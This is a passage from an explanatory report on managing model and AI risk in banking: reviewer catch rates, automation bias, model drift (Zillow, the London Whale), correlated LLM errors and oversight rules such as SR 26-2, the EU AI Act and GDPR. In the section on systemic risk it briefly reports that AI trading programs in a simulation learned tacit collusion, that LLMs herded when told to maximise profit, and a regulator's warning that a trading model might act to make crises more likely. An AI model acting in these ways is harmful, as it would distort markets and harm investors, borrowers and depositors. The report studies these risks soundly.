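A bank could add two false recommendations to the 200 that the reviewer checks each day, and have software cancel them before they take effect. After 50 working days it would have 100 tests. If the reviewer caught 30, the true catch rate would probably be between 21% and 39%, which is enough to show that the review misses most errors. The bank should also have someone thoroughly examine a random sample of the reviewer's overrides, to see how many sound recommendations the reviewer overrode.

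Without that second check, planted errors could make the review worse. Suppose they raise the reviewer's catch rate from 30% to 60%, but the reviewer also becomes quicker to object and overturns 10% of sound recommendations instead of 5%. Each day, the review then fixes 2.4 real errors and wrongly overturns 19.6 sound recommendations. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the net harm doubles. But for the loan approvals, where defaults are expensive, the daily gain doubles from $2,300 to $4,600. Airports can accept many false alarms because each usually leads only to a bag search.

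The planted errors need to resemble real ones. The experts in *EduPanel* noticed 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Reviewers may work harder when they suspect a test, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than the real one.

### Sending only doubtful cases to people

A reviewer with fewer cases can examine each more closely. Suppose the model can identify the 20 most doubtful of its 200 daily recommendations, and these contain three of the four errors. At the original rates, the reviewer would fix 0.9 cases a day and spoil 0.85, for almost no net gain. But if having ten times as long for each case raises the catch rate to 70% and cuts wrong overturns to 2%, the reviewer would fix 2.1 cases a day and spoil 0.3.

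It also helps if the software identifies the suspected problem. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates such a system for American food benefits. In ordinary risk-based review, staff receive the cases most likely to contain an error and must search for it, whereas the simulated AI points to a particular issue, such as a data-entry mistake. The simulation assumes that 80% of flags are right and that staff fix 80% of the real errors they review, which gives 64 corrections per 100 flags. If only 15% of the flags were right, as in the invented fraud screen, the same staff would make 12 corrections. The savings therefore depend heavily on the assumed accuracy of the flags, which a real system would have to demonstrate.

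The German research institute HIIG found in a case study of lending that human judgement is most important in ambiguous cases. But the car-loan experiment showed that people do not always judge doubtful cases well. The reviewer may need new evidence, for example from phoning one of the manufacturer's customers.

The model's most dangerous errors may be the ones it makes with high confidence, which never reach a reviewer under this arrangement. The bank should also check a random sample of the other 180 cases. If those cases contain one error a day, a reviewer who checks ten of them a day and misses nothing would find an error about every 18 working days. That is enough to detect a serious problem eventually, but EDPS points out that such a check usually comes after the decision has affected someone.

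### Keeping reviewers skilled

If the model handles all the routine applications, underwriters may struggle to judge the unusual ones, because they are out of practice and no longer have a fresh sense of what a normal application looks like. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983, noting that automation leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate. EDPS cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its automated systems failed and the pilots could not respond effectively, partly because of inadequate training.

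Ibrahim and colleagues argue that LLMs could weaken a broader set of skills than earlier tools did, including writing and critical reasoning. People need these skills to check LLMs, which are less reliable than calculators. Losing speed at mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are almost always right. Their argument is mainly about what may happen, and there is little direct evidence on professionals who have used LLMs for years.

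A bank can protect against the risk with a little regular practice. An underwriter who assesses two complete applications a week without the model, at an hour each, spends 5% of a 40-hour week on it. Some should be ordinary applications and others old ones with known outcomes, so that the underwriter gets immediate feedback. The bank can also use the results to check whether its underwriters are getting worse and whether they are still good enough to overrule the model.

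Training should include examples of the model's failures. The EDPS cites research showing that people who experience failures during training are less prone to automation bias. Junior analysts need more unaided work than experienced ones, since they have to learn the skill before they can maintain it.

### Signs of a review that exists only on paper

A near-zero override rate is a warning sign if the model is known to make mistakes. The share of errors caught can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 0.2% of all recommendations, they catch at most 10% of the errors, even if every override is correct.

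An organisation needs to find out why its override rate is low before it blames the reviewers. EDPS reports that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, which could be sensible if the system was usually right. In Poland's job centres, review was more clearly nominal. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

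Time per case is another useful sign. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. If most approvals in the log came within ten seconds of opening a three-page memo, the reviewer did not read those memos. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer read the memo, because a file can stay open during lunch. The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the source documents.

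Without written reasons, a bank can't tell a careful decision from a careless one. But if it requires reasons only for overrides, accepting the recommendation becomes easier than overriding it. The bank can avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, including which evidence the reviewer checked. If the same sentence has been pasted into 50 files, that suggests no one is reading the reasons.

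Finally, overrides should sometimes lead to changes in the model. If underwriters correct the same misread invoice format 40 times in a month and the developers never fix it, the bank keeps paying for the same correction, and the underwriters may conclude that objecting is pointless. Someone with the authority to change or suspend the model should review the overrides regularly and tell the underwriters what happened to their objections. That authority is an element of what bank supervisors call effective challenge.

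## Watching for changed conditions and shared errors

A model can pass every test and still fail a year later, because the tests measure only how well it worked under the conditions at the time. A bank that keeps using the model has to watch for changes in those conditions. The bank also needs to know how many other banks rely on the same model, because they would all make the same mistake at once.

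### How a tested model stops working

Sometimes the cases a model assesses change. For example, a bank that has always lent to large manufacturers may start lending to small ones. At other times, a relationship the model depends on stops holding. Falling orders might no longer predict default, for instance, if the government began guaranteeing manufacturers' debts.

These two problems can look the same in a bank's accounts. Suppose a model gives large firms a 2% chance of default and small firms 6%, and both figures were right when the bank tested them on 1,000 borrowers.

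| | Large firms | Small firms | Defaults the model predicts | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time of the test | 800 | 200 | 28 | 28 |
| The bank takes on more small firms | 400 | 600 | 44 | 44 |
| Small firms become riskier | 800 | 200 | 28 | 44 |

In the second row the model is still right, and the bank only has to decide whether it wants so many small borrowers. In the third row the true risk for small firms has risen to 14%, and the bank needs a new model. A manager who sees only the 44 defaults can't tell which has happened. Changes in facts the model doesn't record are even harder to spot. For example, a new broker might send the bank applicants that other lenders have refused.

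A rare event may have no precedent in the data. Banks measure trading risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1% or 5%. After President Trump announced tariffs in April 2025, the largest American banks had losses above their VaR more often than in any quarter since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. Goldman Sachs had two such losses, of $153 million and $142 million. The banks also had record trading revenues that quarter, so these losses are evidence that the models underestimated the market swings rather than a sign of financial trouble.

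People also change their behavior in response to a model. Once applicants learn that a lender's score rewards a large bank balance, some will borrow from relatives for a week to raise theirs, and the balance will then predict repayment less well.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The default rate among 500 ordinary borrowers is a risk. The chance that a new kind of sanction will close the manufacturer's largest market is much closer to uncertainty. An LLM will give an equally precise-looking probability for either. The credit committee can tell them apart by looking for past forecasts of similar events to check each one against.

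One method that needs no probabilities is to compare the largest possible regret from each choice, meaning how much worse it could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. In the earlier example, protection on the loan costs $4 million and saves $40 million if the manufacturer defaults. The bank's largest possible regret is $4 million if it buys protection and $36 million if it doesn't, so buying is the better choice by this method.

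This method ignores evidence the bank does have. Under it, the bank would pay up to $20 million for the same protection even if default were extremely unlikely. The method makes sense only when the committee can't tell whether the chance of default is 1% or 30%.

### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, which runs property websites, began buying homes in 2018. It made cash offers, renovated the houses and resold them. This required forecasting each house's price three to six months ahead, as its chief executive, Rich Barton, explained on an earnings call (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each home.

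In the first half of 2021, prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast. Zillow made 5.76% per home in the second quarter, far outside its target range, and decided to buy faster. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). But the market was already cooling. In what seems to have been Zillow's main price range, annual growth in the number of homes sold fell from 48% in May to about 3%, according to Fortune (2021). Prices were still rising, but much more slowly, and Zillow's forecasts were now too high.

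Zillow stopped making new purchases in October, blaming a backlog of renovations, and announced on 2 November that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own (Zillow Group (2021)). It expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter. On a $400,000 house, a gain of about $23,000 would become a loss of about $24,000 in six months. The later losses on homes were smaller than Zillow had expected, but the division still lost $881 million before tax in 2021 (Zillow Group (2022)).

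Barton blamed the forecasts, saying that the error rate was "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2022) summarises a different account from investors who are suing the company. They allege that Zillow was missing its buying targets and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its rivals. Between about June and August 2021, it allegedly raised its offers to an average of 4% to 8% above what its algorithm and pricing analysts indicated.

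The same project allegedly cut contractors' pay and the amount of work done on each house. Many contractors then turned jobs down, leaving Zillow with homes it could not sell (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024)). These allegations are set for trial in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

Both accounts can be partly true. The model failed to forecast the rise in prices and then the slowdown, but managers chose to expand after a quarter in which its forecasts had been badly wrong in the company's favour. If the allegations are right, managers also raised offers by about as much as the expected loss per home, although some of that increase may have corrected offers that were too low.

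Zillow's forecast errors probably became more expensive because sellers were more likely to accept offers that were too high. Only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. Suppose half the offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that 16% of sellers accept the high ones and 4% the low ones. The offers are right on average and 10% of sellers accept, but 80% of the homes the company buys are overpriced, and it overpays by an average of 3%. Testing the forecasts on all homes would miss this problem, so a company has to check its errors on the homes it bought.

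### JPMorgan's London Whale

JPMorgan's losses in 2012 came from its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. The office's London traders held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts like the credit default swap on the manufacturer's loan. The press called the trader behind the positions the "London Whale" because they were so large. A letter to regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2013) draws on an investigation of the bank's internal records.

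In late 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that determines how much capital a bank must hold. Traders estimated that selling enough of the portfolio would cost $400 million to $516 million. The office decided instead to buy new positions that were supposed to offset the old ones, and to look for models that would produce lower risk estimates.

| Date | Event |
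|---|---|
| Early summer 2011 | A head of trading asks an analyst for a new VaR model that gives lower figures |
| January 2012 | The office exceeds its own VaR limit and the whole bank's for four days in a row |
| Late January | The bank approves the new model, which halves the portfolio's reported VaR on its first day |
| January to March | Traders increase the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion |
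| Early March | Another model warns of a possible $6.3 billion loss within a year, and a senior risk manager calls the figure "garbage" |
| 23 March | The head of the office stops the trading |
| May | The bank discloses a loss of about $2 billion and brings back the old VaR model |
| December | Losses exceed $6.2 billion |

The new model had faults. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reports that staff copied data by hand from one spreadsheet to another, and Treasury & Risk (2013) reports that a formula error lowered the VaR. JPMorgan's own task force found that the formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates rather than by their average, which the modeller had meant to use. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average but only 4.8% of the sum, so the error halved the measured movement. The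 modeller had never built a VaR model before and did not get the help he asked for, according to CFO magazine.

But the bank had two other models that gave good warnings. The old VaR model would have shown the growing portfolio breaking both limits. The $6.3 billion warning came in time to prevent the very large trades of late March. That figure came close to the final loss partly by luck, because it described a very bad year rather than the most likely result, but it had the scale of the danger right. Managers chose the model that reported less risk, used it to end a breach without selling anything, and then let the portfolio triple. A correct spreadsheet would not have prevented those decisions. The bank's supervisor later found that the bank was using 40 VaR models its own reviewers had rejected.

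The managers had one reasonable argument. Losses should have exceeded the old model's VaR on about five days in 100, yet this had not happened once in the previous year. If each day were independent, the chance of 250 days in a row without such a loss would be about one in 370,000. The old model probably overstated the risk in a calm year, but that doesn't show it would overstate the risk of a much larger portfolio in a worse year, and it didn't justify trusting a hurried replacement.

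### When many firms make the same mistake

A bank can survive an error that would be a disaster if every bank made it at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 5% chance of badly misjudging the same risk this year.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that are wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that at least three are wrong | 1.2% | 5% |
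| Chance that all ten are wrong | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Each bank faces the same risk in both columns, so none has a reason of its own to avoid the shared model. But sharing a model endangers the borrowers and depositors who need some of the banks to keep working. Using different models doesn't remove that danger if they still share something else, such as a data supplier. If all ten banks use a supplier with a 1% chance of a fault serious enough to make every model give wrong results, the chance of a joint failure is at least 1%, about 100 billion times the figure for independent models.

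### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Something like this happened to hedge funds that used computers to choose shares. Many of them bought shares their models rated cheap and bet against others that looked expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would barely affect them. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable funds suffered unprecedented losses. Reported losses for the month to date ranged from 5% to 30%.

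The likely cause, according to *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007), is that one large fund or trading desk had to sell its portfolio quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned. It also bought back shares it had bet against, which raised their prices, so similar funds that had made the same bets lost on both sides. Funds that had borrowed heavily lost several times as much. If a fund's positions are six times its capital, a 2% loss on them costs it 12% of that capital.

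Many funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses for the rest. Prices partly recovered on Friday 10 August, too late for the funds that had already sold. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trades and called their explanation tentative. They tested it with a simulated strategy and, later, with detailed trading data. The later study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), points to a short sell-off on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, and finds that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares temporarily withdrew, starting on 8 August.

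The funds' risk models had left out how many rivals held the same shares, but Khandani and Lo do not think the algorithms had broken down. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a normal distribution, a loss that large would occur about once in 10¹³⁵ years, so the sensible conclusion is that the assumed distribution was wrong.

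### How often language models share errors

Two LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their answers may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that chose at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

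This weakens the common safeguard of asking a second model and investigating any disagreement. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 50 of 1,000 questions. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, they will agree on 30 of those questions, and the bank will notice only the other 20. If the models chose their wrong answers at random, it would notice about 33.

Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, so changing suppliers helps somewhat. However, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Firms that all buy the best models may therefore make more similar mistakes as those models improve.

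The 2026 forecasting studies by Spiro and by Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues found that models' errors were more closely correlated on events after their training data ended, so models may make the most similar errors when conditions are new and a second opinion would be most useful.

Regulators have warned about this for several years. In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, listed reliance on a few suppliers and closer correlation between markets among the main dangers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. It added that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely.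 Both bodies were describing possible harms and did not find that AI had already caused a crisis.

### Herding and collusion among AI traders

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) had LLMs repeat a classic study of herding. Traders herd when they ignore their own information and copy earlier traders. In the study, each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value, sees what others have done and then decides whether to buy or sell. The LLMs relied mostly on their own hints and herded less than the people in the original study. If investors follow advice from LLMs, they might create fewer bubbles.

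But the LLMs did herd in some versions where they were told to maximise profit and copying others was the profitable choice. The experiment is good evidence about copying, but it barely tests the danger of shared errors, because each trader gets a separate hint. Ten real funds that use one LLM to read the same company report would get nearly the same hint, and could all sell within minutes without copying each other.

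AI traders may also learn to avoid competing with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs made higher profits than they would have in a competitive market, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

This happened in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned to trade gently unless the price suggested that a rival had traded aggressively, and then to respond with aggressive trading of their own, which made it unprofitable to be the first to trade aggressively. In noisier markets, they gave up on aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses and rarely tried it again. Because they all learned with the same bias, they all became too cautious. This second kind of collusion would be hard to prosecute,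 since no program is punishing another. These were simple learning programs in a small artificial market, so the simulation shows that such collusion is possible, but not how common it is.

### What to log and check

A bank can't investigate a failure if it doesn't know what inputs the model used. For each decision, it should log the inputs and their dates, the model's version, the forecast, what people decided and, later, the outcome. For an LLM, it should also keep the prompt and the search results. It should log every change to a model as well, including who asked for it, why, and what the old version's output would have been.

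The quickest check compares current applicants with those in the original test, because it needs no outcomes. A common measure is the population stability index, which adds up the following for each group of applicants:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Lenders often treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift. When the share of small firms rises from 20% to 60%, as in the second row of the first table, the index is 0.72. In the third row, where small firms become riskier but their share stays the same, the index is zero.

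To find that second problem, the bank has to check calibration within each group. The model predicts 12 defaults among the 200 small firms, and luck would typically shift this by about three, so 28 is a clear warning. To avoid waiting a year for defaults, the bank can run the same check on payments that are 30 days late. It should also investigate surprisingly good results. Zillow's 5.76% gain was as clear a sign of bad forecasting as its later losses, and a rule that treated both the same way would have triggered a review before the company bought thousands more homes.

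### When to pause and what to do instead

People should set the limits before anyone has a reason to dispute them, and give someone outside the business the authority to enforce them. JPMorgan had limits, but the office that breached them got a new model. Nobody should be allowed to end a breach by replacing the model that detected it. Demos, an American advocacy group, says best practice is to run a new risk model beside the old one for several months. During that time, the stricter of the two models' figures should apply.

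How sensitive the limits should be depends on what a false alarm costs. In the earlier example of 10,000 loan applicants, the bank earned about $2.96 million with its scoring model and careful underwriters, compared with about $1.91 million if underwriters had to review everyone without the model. If the 10,000 apply over a year, pausing the model for a week costs about $20,000. If the default rate among automatically approved borrowers doubled, the extra 110 defaults a year would cost about $715,000. A week's pause that would reveal this problem is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the problem exists is more than about 3%.

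That calculation assumes that, without the model, the underwriters could review 10,000 applications instead of their usual 2,000. The bank needs a fallback that its staff can carry out, such as an older scoring model with stricter cut-offs, or a temporary limit on new customers. Staff should practise it for a day at least twice a year, with the main system switched off. A fallback that uses the same cloud provider or data feed may fail along with the model.

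Pausing also doesn't cancel commitments the firm has already made. Zillow stopped making new purchases in October 2021 but still had to complete those it had agreed to. A trading fund that sells everything at once can cause the loss it wants to avoid, so a pause might mean taking no new positions and gradually reducing old ones.

### Stress tests across models

Testing each model separately misses the faults they share. SR 26-2, guidance from American supervisors, covers this problem under aggregate model risk. A bank should start by listing which models share a supplier, data or an underlying LLM. It can then run one false input, such as property values that are 15% too high, through all of them and add up the effects. The credit score, the collateral value and the LLM's memo might all make the manufacturer's loan look safer, and the committee would mistake them for three independent pieces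 of evidence.

Supervisors can give the same few hundred cases to many banks and compare the answers, which no single bank can do. If eight of ten banks misjudge the same borrowers, the banking system has less variety than its list of suppliers suggests. Funds can run a similar test themselves by estimating what they would lose if rivals with similar portfolios had to sell in the same week. They should include their own emergency limits in the test, because in August 2007 funds that cut their positions to control their losses helped spread losses to other funds.

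## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

A bank that logs every forecast and sets strict limits still needs specific people responsible for acting on them. The law assigns some of these duties, but the rules vary by tool and borrower, and few apply to the hedge on the $100 million loan, so the bank has to assign most of the responsibility for that decision itself.

### SR 26-2, the American guidance on bank models

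Large American banks used to manage model risk under SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates.

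The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. It covers the software that estimates the manufacturer's chance of default at 7%, but not the division of $4 million by $40 million that sets the committee's 10% threshold. An error in the $40 million could change the decision as easily as an error in the 7%. The definition would also exclude a rule as crude as Robodebt's income averaging.

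Banks should match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the business, measured for example by the size of the loans it affects. A model used to manage financial risk or meet a regulatory requirement generally deserves more attention than one used for neither. A model that predicts defaults on $20 billion of corporate loans is material by both tests. A bank might only need to list a model that forecasts branch queues and watch for staff using it for something more important.

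Validation normally comes before a model's first use and has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness: reviewers examine whether the design, data and assumptions suit the purpose.
- Outcomes analysis: they compare the model's output with what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check whether changes in clients, products or markets have made the model less accurate.

A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, if it tells users about the limitations and restricts or closely watches the model's use. It should assess its models in aggregate as well as one by one.

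"Effective challenge" is the guidance's term for critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. JPMorgan's reviewers evidently lacked the standing, because the bank went on using 40 VaR models they had rejected. SR 11-7 put more emphasis than SR 26-2 on separating validators from developers. Under SR 26-2, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure. That gives banks useful flexibility, but a validator who reports to the head of lending may struggle to delay a model that the head of lending wants.

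The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also suit smaller ones with many complex models. It isn't binding, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. For example, an examiner could act if an untested model led to unsafe lending.

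### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, and leaves banks to choose controls for it under their own general risk governance. A credit committee may therefore assess a borrower using both a default score that the guidance covers and an LLM-written memo that it doesn't.

The OCC said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the guidance, that the agencies planned a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Such a request only gathers comments, but it can be a first step towards new rules. The request was still only a plan in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. The FDIC has published a separate request about its examinations of banks'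 computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

The OCC partly filled the gap with the examiner framework it published on 4 November, which refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term. The framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The framework's four risk tiers depend on seven factors, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026): a decision's consequences, its reversibility, its effect on customers or finances, the sensitivity of the data, and the system's autonomy, explainability and origin. Technical sophistication is not one of the factors, and the OCC (2026) says a simple agent that can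 start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

The OCC's framework distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves an action beforehand, from a person "on the loop", who watches and can intervene as the system acts by itself. Both need the expertise, information, authority and capacity to stop the system, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals can undermine oversight. A reviewer with 200 recommendations a day and 2.4 minutes for each might have the expertise, information and authority but lack the capacity.

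Banks face some pressure even without binding rules. In October, regulators were asking them whether they could audit their AI agents' decisions and how they would shut an agent down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Banks also generally cannot pass their accountability to a supplier. But the new guidance on suppliers that US agencies have proposed would not be enforceable either, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026).

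### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding and carries fines. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness, or if public authorities use them to decide who gets essential benefits or whether to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. The credit category covers only individuals, so it applies when a bank scores a manufacturer's finance director for a mortgage but not when it scores the manufacturer itself.

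Companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, document the design and build in logging and human oversight. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and keep the logs. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires public bodies, and lenders that score individuals, to assess how a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires a supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the user organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Amendments in 2026 weakened the Act's general duty to teach staff about AI but left the more specific duty in Article 26 in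 place, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026).

A lender can't escape these duties by adding a human underwriter. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself stop a system from being high-risk. An exception covers systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

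The amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for credit scoring, public benefits and the Act's other listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

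Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

The high-risk rules don't apply to a private lender's credit model in use before December 2027 unless someone significantly changes its design. This gives the lender a reason not to rebuild an old model, even when conditions have changed enough that it should.

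### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to many of these decisions. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

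In the earlier example of 10,000 loan applicants, software refused the 1,000 riskiest. A European lender would need an exception under Article 22 for those refusals and would have to offer a human review. The 2,000 applications sent to underwriters would fall outside the article, provided the underwriters really made the decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice considered automated credit scoring in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method only in broad terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

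Without the ruling, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it didn't make the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a formula alone is not enough.

The court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high refusal rate among low-scoring applicants doesn't prove that underwriters are copying the score. To show that they aren't, the lender needs files that record the evidence each underwriter examined.

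### Britain, Singapore, Canada and American agencies

Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make more of their significant decisions by software alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. People can still get an explanation, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. These limits and safeguards apply only when a decision lacked "meaningful human involvement". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee on human rights concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a person does not meet that standard. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, who advises a British government department on science, adds that they need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

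In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk, including risk from generative AI and AI agents.

Canada's bank supervisor also covers AI, machine learning and older modelling methods in a single guideline, E-23, which takes effect in May 2027. A federal directive sorts the government's own automated decision systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

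A White House memorandum of April 2025 set rules for American federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, such as a system that largely determines who gets a benefit. Agencies had a year to put in place testing, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way to appeal. They had to stop using systems that fell short unless a senior official granted a waiver.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

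Many of these rules assume that a person will catch a system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that rely on such oversight and argued that the assumption is wrong. People generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies offer little protection. They also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a biased score by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, without having to justify using the score.

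In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they received written warnings about the tool and did not treat the score as decisive. The court did not require evidence that judges who had read the warnings would use the scores well.

Experiments on reviewers and the study of bail overrides support the first part of Green's argument as it applies to the typical person. An agency can find the exceptions only by measuring each person's results, which the oversight policies rarely require.

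Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when organisations do it badly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026) identifies 14 factors that affect whether people improve automated decisions about online content. Such lists can help an organisation design a review, but a reviewer who meets every condition may still miss most errors.

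Others defend human oversight as a matter of rights, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate. This is a good argument for letting people appeal to an official who can reverse the decision, but a weaker one for having an official approve thousands of uncontested decisions.

The reviewer from the earlier example, who corrected 1.2 errors a day and introduced 9.8, makes a useful test of the rules.

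| Rule | What the rule expects | Could this reviewer satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Experts who test and challenge the model | Yes, because it doesn't cover reviewers of individual cases |
| OCC framework | A reviewer with expertise, information, authority and capacity | Perhaps not, if an examiner thinks 2.4 minutes is too short |
| EU AI Act | A trained overseer who can override the system and knows about automation bias | Yes, because Article 14 sets no minimum for errors caught |
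| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who really takes part in the decision | Yes, and frequent overrides would even help to prove it |
| Canadian directive | A person who makes the final decision in high-impact cases | Yes |

SR 26-2 comes closest to what Green wants where it advises banks to use outcomes to evaluate expert judgement that a model's design relies on heavily. A bank could easily evaluate its reviewers' overrides in the same way.

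Green would replace these rules with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but the public can approve a harsh system, and a private bank has no electorate to approve its plans. Removing a weak human check before a better one exists could also make things worse by leaving no human check, as with Robodebt's debt notices.

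In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board took a similar view, suggesting that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

### Madeleine Elish and the nearest human

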